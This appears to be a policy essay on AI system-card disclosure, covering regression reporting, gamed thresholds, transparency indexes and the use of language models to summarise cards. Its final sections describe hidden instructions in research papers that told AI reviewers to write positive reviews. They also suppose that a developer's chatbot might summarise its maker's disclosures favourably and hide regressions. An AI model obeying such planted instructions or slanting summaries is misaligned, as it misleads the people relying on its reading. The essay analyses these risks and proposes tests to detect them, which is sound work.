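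One reason may be where the warning appeared. American Banker's *CARD Act Disclosures May Have Little Sway Over Consumers* reports that card companies left it off their online payment screens, so customers who paid online wouldn't see it unless they opened the full statement. Many borrowers may also have lacked the money to pay more. Clearing $3,000 in three years at 18% interest takes about $108 a month, which someone with only $75 to spare can't pay even if they know the figure.

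### Companies that cut their reports to avoid a summary

American public companies must list the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Since 2020, a company whose list runs past 15 pages has also had to put a summary of up to two pages near the front of the report. Of these rules, this one is the most similar to a mandatory first page for system cards, and it has worked badly.

Companies just over the limit shortened their lists to avoid writing the summary, according to *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K*, a letter that Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) sent to the securities regulator about their research. The companies that seem to have done this were together worth more than $2.6 trillion. Those most exposed to legal and regulatory risk were the most likely to do it, apparently because it was unclear what counted as an adequate summary or how a court would treat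 one.

Most companies that wrote a summary copied the subheadings from the full list. Donelson and colleagues found no evidence that investors benefited. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* that the regulator's chairman, Paul Atkins, has complained that many companies kept their long lists and added a summary on top.

An experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the summaries needed links between each risk and the related figures in the accounts. In it, 100 amateur investors read a realistic company report for about 20 minutes. A risk summary didn't change how risky they thought the company was, but the links raised their estimates where the risk justified it. The links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, who may already have been making those connections.

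### When prominence changes behaviour

| Fact moved to the front | One comparable number? | Visible when choosing? | Alternative at hand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price with fees | Yes | Yes | Cheaper seats on the same page | Spending about 17% lower |
| Shelf price with tax | Yes | Yes | Other products, or none | Sales about 8% lower |
| Three-year card payment | Yes | Often not, for people paying online | Only for people with spare money | 0.4 points more accounts paying at that rate |
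| Summary of company risks | No | Not usually | Other shares | No detectable benefit |

Prominence seems to work when people see one comparable number at the moment they choose and can easily choose something else. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most. The price experiments also had the advantage that people already know what a dollar is worth, whereas a rise from 3% to 9% on a biology test needs at least a sentence of explanation.

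A bank considering an upgrade could still meet all the conditions. Its officer can compare the old model's result with the new one's. She makes her choice when she approves the switch, so the worst regression should appear in the upgrade notice as well as on the card's first page. She can keep the old model instead, but only if the developer still offers it. A law could require developers to keep offering the old model for, say, six months after a release with a serious regression, unless the old model had a dangerous flaw.

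### A first page for system cards

The page below is for an imaginary model. Each of its four entries would link to the pages of the card that describe the method.

| Entry | What the developer might report |
|---|---|
| Safety regressions since the previous model | Gave usable help with 9% of dangerous biology requests, up from 3% (one attempt each) |
| Risk thresholds reached or not ruled out | Cybersecurity: reached. Biology: not ruled out |
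| Required tests not run | Conversations about self-harm lasting more than 20 messages |
| Results outsiders can't reproduce | Success rate of cyberattacks, which depends on private software; one named evaluator saw the full results |

The public body that chooses the tests for a standard form could also decide which of them count for the regressions entry and how large a change qualifies. If developers decided, they could set the threshold just above their own worst result. Even a neutral rule can be gamed. Suppose developers had to list only statistically significant changes, and on a biology test of 100 requests the old model helped with three and the new one with nine. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so under the usual 5% standard the developer could omit the result. With 500 requests, the same percentages would be strong evidence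 of a real difference. The rule therefore needs a minimum test size.

The rule also needs to catch gradual declines in safety. If developers must report only rises of two points or more, a developer could go from 3% to 9% in four releases of 1.5 points each and never report anything. Comparing each model with the safest one from the past two years, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would make this much harder.

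Thresholds are more awkward, because each developer sets its own in its frontier AI framework and would also decide whether its model had reached them. It could raise a threshold before a release, or answer "not ruled out" to everything, which is safe for the company but tells readers little. The page should therefore show whether a threshold's definition has changed since the last model. A developer that leaves a danger off the list should have to name the test that ruled it out. Finding no evidence of a danger, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, wouldn't be enough. The page should also include a line from any outside evaluator who disagrees.

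The entry for tests not run would be endless without a list of the tests that developers are supposed to run, which the same public body could keep. This entry may be the most valuable, because readers often can't tell now whether a developer skipped a test or withheld the result. With the entry, a developer that ran a listed test and disliked the result would have to either publish it or falsely report that it hadn't run the test.

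A developer could avoid reporting a test as missing by running a token version of it. If a model helps with 9% of dangerous requests, a test with only ten requests will find no failures 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). The list would therefore have to specify a minimum effort for each test. Disclosing a missing test also creates a security risk, because attackers could use the entry to decide what to try first. Where that risk is serious, the developer could report the missing test to the regulator and publish only its general subject.

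The developer would list the results that outsiders can't reproduce, as defined in the rule. A result would qualify if it depends on private questions, unpublished settings or a version of the model that the public can't use. The list should cover only results that the company uses in its executive summary or launch announcement, because a developer could otherwise hide an important result among many trivial ones. Some results have to stay private, especially in biology, so listing a result shouldn't count as an accusation.

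The securities rule also suggests that the duty shouldn't depend on a card's length, or developers will shorten their cards to avoid it, and that an AI disclosure rule should require particular numbers, because a developer told to "summarize the main risks" can copy its chapter headings. If the British tests had been on the public list, the sevenfold increase that Anthropic's executive summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left out would have been hard to miss on such a page.

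### Unlisted risks and tired readers

The first page will draw attention away from everything left off it. A bank officer who sees no regressions there may conclude that the model is safe, and a developer will have its engineers work on the listed tests. I expect this to be the page's most serious drawback in practice, though nobody has measured it for AI.

A partial remedy is to reserve a line for the worst result from any test not on the list and let an outside evaluator choose that result.

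Adding more entries would be a poor solution. In an experiment reported in *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds*, Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey found that adding unlikely risks to a disclosure can dilute the likelier ones and lead some investors to think the overall risk is lower. A developer could exploit this by listing remote dangers, which is a good reason to limit the disclosure to one page and set a minimum size for the changes it reports.

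Readers also stop noticing warnings that never change. Since the 1980s, California has required warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, and businesses post them in so many hotels and car parks that few visitors can learn much from them. As with sesame on food labels, a business risks little by including a warning that isn't needed.

The regressions entry would at least vary from model to model, but it could produce false alarms. If a developer runs sixty tests on two equally safe models, one or two will probably show a significant decline by chance at the 5% standard. The developer should be able to repeat a test with fresh questions, as long as it publishes both results. Without that requirement, it could keep repeating the test until the regression disappeared.

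### What American law lets a state compel

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The lenient standard for factual, uncontroversial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio required him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court upheld the requirement because it was reasonably related to preventing deception.

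*X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling against California's content-moderation law, shows a limit to that leniency. The law required large social-media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California argued that the companies only had to describe their own policies, but the court held that those descriptions still expressed views on contested political questions.

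On the proposed first page, the entries for regressions and for tests not run are closer to the lawyer's disclosure about court costs. The thresholds entry is at greater risk because "not ruled out" is a judgement about a disputed danger, even when the developer wrote the threshold. A developer might also argue that the choice of tests is controversial, or that a system card isn't commercial speech. The same court is also considering xAI's appeal over California's training-data law, and its ruling may show how it treats required disclosures of facts about AI.

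Lawmakers who require a disclosure to be prominent need to justify how prominent it must be. San Francisco required a health warning to fill a fifth of every advertisement for sugary drinks. The Ninth Circuit blocked the rule in 2019, partly because the evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. One page at the front of a 319-page card is a much lighter burden, particularly if the developer can add its own explanation underneath, but a large warning on every chatbot screen would be harder to defend. Lawmakers could also make each entry a separate legal duty, so that a court could strike down the thresholds entry and leave the test results in place.

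## Summaries by third parties and by machines

The bank's compliance officer doesn't have to read a system card if somebody she trusts reads it for her. An intermediary is a third party, human or machine, that reads disclosures and passes on a score or summary. The 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takes about six hours to read, so a thousand banks would spend 6,000 hours reading it. One specialist could study it for 60 hours and send them all a one-page summary, which would take about a hundredth of the effort.

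If people rely on an expert's summary of a disclosure, a developer that wants to hide a bad result has to confuse someone who is paid to keep reading. But the developer has only that one reader to confuse, and may be able to choose or pay them.

### Why a good developer might confuse a certifier

Financial regulators, auditors and academic reviewers have all been accused of approving things they don't understand. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models how this can happen even when the certifier is rational and honest.

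In AI terms, a certifier must approve or reject a model that is either good or bad. The developer knows which it is and decides how complex to make its report. A more complex report takes more effort to understand, so the certifier settles for understanding less. A developer with a bad model can always copy the reporting style of one with a good model, so the certifier can't infer anything from the complexity itself.

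In one version, the certifier's impression of the model is a number that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1. It averages m for good models and −m for bad ones, where m measures how well she understood the report. She does best by approving any model whose impression is above

ln[(share of bad models × cost of approving one) ÷ (share of good models × cost of rejecting one)] ÷ 2m.

Suppose both mistakes are equally bad and 80% of models are good. If m is 0.8, the cutoff is −0.87. If a more complex report reduces m to 0.4, the cutoff falls to −1.73, because the certifier learns less from the report and relies more on her prior belief that most models are good.

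| Share of models that are good | Report | Good models approved | Bad models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Simpler (m = 0.8) | 95% | 53% |
| 80% | More complex (m = 0.4) | 98% | 91% |
| 20% | Simpler (m = 0.8) | 47% | 5% |
| 20% | More complex (m = 0.4) | 9% | 2% |

When the certifier starts out inclined to approve, complexity helps developers with good models because the certifier is less likely to reject those models by mistake, but it helps developers with bad models far more. When the certifier starts out inclined to reject, complexity hurts both kinds of developer, and those with good models simplify their disclosures.

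The certifier's skill matters too. If she could reach m = 2, she would approve 99% of good models and only 5% of bad ones, and a good developer would do slightly better than with the complex report in the table. Good developers gain from complexity mainly when the subject is so hard that even a plain report leaves the certifier unsure.

The model has several possible outcomes, and Perez-Richet and Prady assume that the outcome preferred by good senders will prevail. This assumption is debatable, but their account of what makes certifiers lenient is plausible without it. They point to optimism about the product, a sender with a good reputation, and a certifier who loses more by rejecting than by approving. An embedded assessor that hopes a developer will invite it back could be in that last position.

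### Credit ratings and sustainability ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, show how payment can bias an intermediary. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the main agencies to rate their bonds. An agency may lose a client if it rates harshly, and it risks little by being lenient unless the bond fails. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

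Access to information was also a problem. Perez-Richet and Prady quote the investor George Soros's 2008 complaint that the agencies "relied on the information provided by the originators of synthetic products". Even if an agency calculates everything correctly, any errors in the seller's figures will carry over into its results.

Complexity can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which a seller collects several ratings and publishes the best. If the errors of three independent agencies have a standard deviation of one grade, the best of the three ratings will be too high by about 0.85 grades on average. If the product is so complicated that the standard deviation is three grades, the best will be too high by about 2.5. An AI developer could similarly hire three evaluators and publish only the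 most favorable report. A rule requiring the developer to name every evaluator it hired would at least show readers that two reports were missing.

Ratings of companies' environmental and social records have a different weakness, which is that they vary between agencies. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in a study published in 2022 and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. The agencies weighted topics differently, which explained 6% of the disagreement. They also covered different topics, which explained 38%, and measured the same topics differently, which explained 56%. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.

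Because ratings disagree, a company with a poor record can usually find one it likes, and readers can't settle the disagreement by adjusting the weight given to each factor. AI ratings have the same problem, and the best-known ones aren't even designed to measure the same thing.

### A fall from 58 to 40

Since 2023, a group of academics has scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing. The model and its release account for 30, and 36 concern how people use the model and what the company does about misuse.

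The team asked 23 companies to write reports covering the indicators, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing the rest. The team then showed each company its draft score, and the replies and corrections that followed added almost ten points on average, so the final score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into the process.

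The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website.

Much of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it is weaker evidence of growing secrecy in the industry than it first appears. Four companies were new, and they averaged 21.5. Among the nine that appeared in both years, the average fell by only about five or six points. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16.

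The remaining fall is also hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team introduced 55 and changed the other 36, often making them stricter. Two of the nine companies also stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a score because outsiders can't find unpublished facts. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

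Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline because they don't depend on how anyone scored them. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, then stopped doing so.

The researchers were open about the changed criteria, and their own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions them just before it gives the two averages. A highlight in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says only that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". A summary of a summary can thus lose the detail a careful reader needs most, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

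### A point for publishing, whatever the result

The 2025 edition moved partway from counting disclosures towards judging whether they are useful. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for writing that its language model was capable of "text generation". It must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it must publish the code and the instructions it gave the model.

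These stricter rules showed that companies reported on their models' capabilities far more often than on their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four had tested for risks and published the results by the time of release. Only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could repeat.

Even so, a company earns its point by disclosing a result, however bad. IBM reported seven safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87, on a scale where higher is better, and would have earned the same point with scores of 0.3. None of the 100 indicators covers whether the new model did worse than the old one. The developer in the biology example could still hide its regression without losing a point. Every company that was scored gets the point for publishing a change log.

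An index like this is more useful against omission than against complexity. It gives companies a public reason to fill gaps, and in 2024 they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But they can fill a gap with boilerplate. For 27 of the 100 indicators in 2025, Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting proprietary information. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals to disclose, such as the risk that attackers would tamper with known sources of training data.

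Customers may have more influence than the index does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But the first group has only four companies, so IBM's own practices account for a good part of the difference.

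### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how safely companies behave, including their disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using whatever weights they thought right.

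Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Comparisons over time are more reliable than in the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition. Still, the experts can apply different standards to the same indicators.

Experts can penalise vague disclosures that would pass a checklist. The experts criticised companies' frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, and the institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A developer that covered every legally required topic in empty prose would probably do badly in an expert review.

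Readers can't tell how the experts reached a grade, because the institute publishes the evidence and the averages but keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven experts agreed or that they disagreed widely. The institute also relies partly on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered.

The publisher's views also affect the contents. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another for answering the institute's own survey. A company could disclose every test result and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. One of the seven experts founded Encode, whose lawyer had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. None of this makes the grades wrong, and an organisation that worries about catastrophe has good reason to look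 hard for signs of it. But a bank should read the grade as an informed opinion from people with a known position.

It would also be of little use in evaluating an upgrade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and published the grades in July. The bank can't tell from the company's C+ whether the new model is worse at biology. Simula's researchers, who compared one card closely with its predecessors, helped readers more with that question than either index could.

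### Fifty models for less than three dollars

People take months to produce an index (the transparency index took a year), while developers release models every few weeks. Machines can read much faster. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used them to score the documents of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

A program by Mamirov and colleagues searches the web for each topic on a list, such as child safety or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Three language models then read the results and label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the program uses the majority label. Safety topics carry the most weight. The program also has to handle inconsistent headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

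| Company | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Mamirov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 out of 100 | C+ | About 80% |
| Meta | 31 out of 100 | D+ | About 80% |
| xAI | 14 out of 100 | F | About 80% |

xAI is near the top of one ranking, at the bottom of another and among the failures in the third. The rankings cover different periods and sometimes different models, and xAI may have improved its documents after the version that scored 14. They also ask different questions. Mamirov and colleagues give only a small weight to computing and energy use, for instance, and theirs is the only ranking of the three in which machines decide what counts as detailed. As with sustainability ratings, a company can advertise whichever result it prefers.

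Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their program's labels and those of human experts, so it is hard to know how much to trust the 80% figure. Using three language models helps less than it seems to. If each model were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but still only 80% if they all made the same mistakes. The label "detailed" has the same weakness as a yes-or-no indicator, because a long and confusing chapter still counts as detailed.

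Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with human researchers by checking which had found more relevant information on each indicator for each of the six companies. On average, the agent found more on 13 indicators and the researchers on eight. The agent was best at finding scattered facts about policies and use, and worst on data and computing, where the answer usually required reading one or two documents closely. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so an expert had to check everything it found.

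### Shorter summaries of company reports

Some of the earliest evidence on language-model summaries comes from finance. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise company filings and the conference calls in which managers discuss results. The summaries were much shorter and amplified the original's overall tone, whether positive or negative. They also explained share-price movements better than the full documents did.

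This suggests that the extra text had diluted the news. Kim and colleagues used the difference in length to measure "bloat", and found that companies with more of it had worse outcomes in financial markets. However, one of them withdrew the preprint in October 2025. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the results are wrong, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The language model's training data may also have included later news about the same companies, and a study of old filings has to rule out that this affected the results.

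In 2018, Hamza Harkous and colleagues built a program that answers questions about a privacy policy by selecting passages from it. For 82% of test questions, at least one of its top three answers was correct. Today's models are far more capable, but they too can only work with what the company wrote, so they cannot make a vague policy precise.

### What a machine can find in a system card

For AI disclosures, machine reading weakens length more than it weakens other tactics. A language model can read a 319-page card in minutes without tiring. The bank's officer, who didn't have time to compare the new card with the previous one, could give it both and ask which safety tests the new model did worse on. The language model could find the two biology results, convert them to the same measure and report a rise from 3% to 9%.

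A reader who uses a machine would have to ask it the right question. If she asks only for a summary, the machine will probably follow the developer's emphasis, since headings and executive summaries are strong clues about what matters. A one-paragraph summary of the Fable 5 card might well repeat that alignment was "roughly comparable" to the previous model's. A regulator could help by publishing a standard list of questions, with an instruction to give the page number for each answer.

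A machine can't recover information that a disclosure omits. It can't turn "billions of tokens" into a precise figure, restore the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, or work out the result of a test nobody ran. It may even hide the omission by changing "may include personal data" to "includes personal data", or by making up a plausible figure.

If people routinely use machines to read disclosures, developers that want to hide something will gain less from long documents and more from vague or incomplete ones. Rules that require exact figures and a list of missing tests would then matter more than rules about readability.

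### Companies that write for machines

Companies have already changed their reports to suit machine readers. Machine downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process and avoided words that software counts as negative.

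Cao and colleagues conclude that machine readers caused the drop in negative language. The best evidence comes from two events that changed how machines read. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, so companies could see which words would count against them. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that many investors could use to judge the tone of a text. The effect of machine readers was stronger at companies that needed to raise money, which had more to gain from a favourable reading, and at those with less to fear from lawsuits.

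Easier processing helps readers, but the change in wording is more worrying because a company can report the same loss in words that aren't on the list. An AI developer could go further by giving its draft card to several popular chatbots and rewriting it until none of their summaries mentioned the biology result. It could do this for a few cents a try while keeping every number in the card correct.

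A cruder method is to hide instructions to the machine in the document. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers. They told AI reviewers to give a positive review, and some were in white text or tiny type. A developer that did this in a system card would take a much greater legal risk than one that merely chose its words carefully, because a court could easily see the purpose.

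A secret list of questions would make the rewriting harder, but it would also stop honest developers from learning what readers need. Publishing the questions and regularly changing the models that answer them would be better. A developer could still write for the models it knew about, but couldn't be sure the next one would read the card the same way.

### When the company makes the summariser

Many people who want to understand Anthropic's card will ask Claude, and many who want to understand OpenAI's will ask ChatGPT. The developer then controls both the document and the machine that explains it. Researchers face the same problem. Wan and colleagues used their Claude-based agent to gather information about six companies, including Anthropic, although they reviewed everything it found. Zhu also relied on Claude to study safety frameworks, some of them Anthropic's.

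A developer's chatbot could summarize the developer's disclosures favorably without being told to. A model trained on its maker's blog posts may pick up their framing, and one trained to avoid harmful claims about real companies may soften criticism of all of them. Deliberate bias would also be hard to notice, because a summary that leaves out one regression looks much like any other short summary.

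Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether AI summaries miss regressions that a disclosure obscures. They could edit copies of a real system card so that each contained ten known regressions, some shown beside the old result and others a hundred pages away from it in a different unit. They could then ask each company's model to list what got worse and count how many regressions it found. To check for favouritism, they could repeat the test with the developer's name changed to a rival's. A model might recognise a famous card despite the new name, so they should also include invented cards.

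The results would go out of date with each new model, and a developer could train its model to pass. A bank can more simply ask models from two rival developers the same question, then check the document itself for any regression that only one of them reports. If both models miss the same regression, though, the officer will approve the upgrade with more confidence than if she had never asked.
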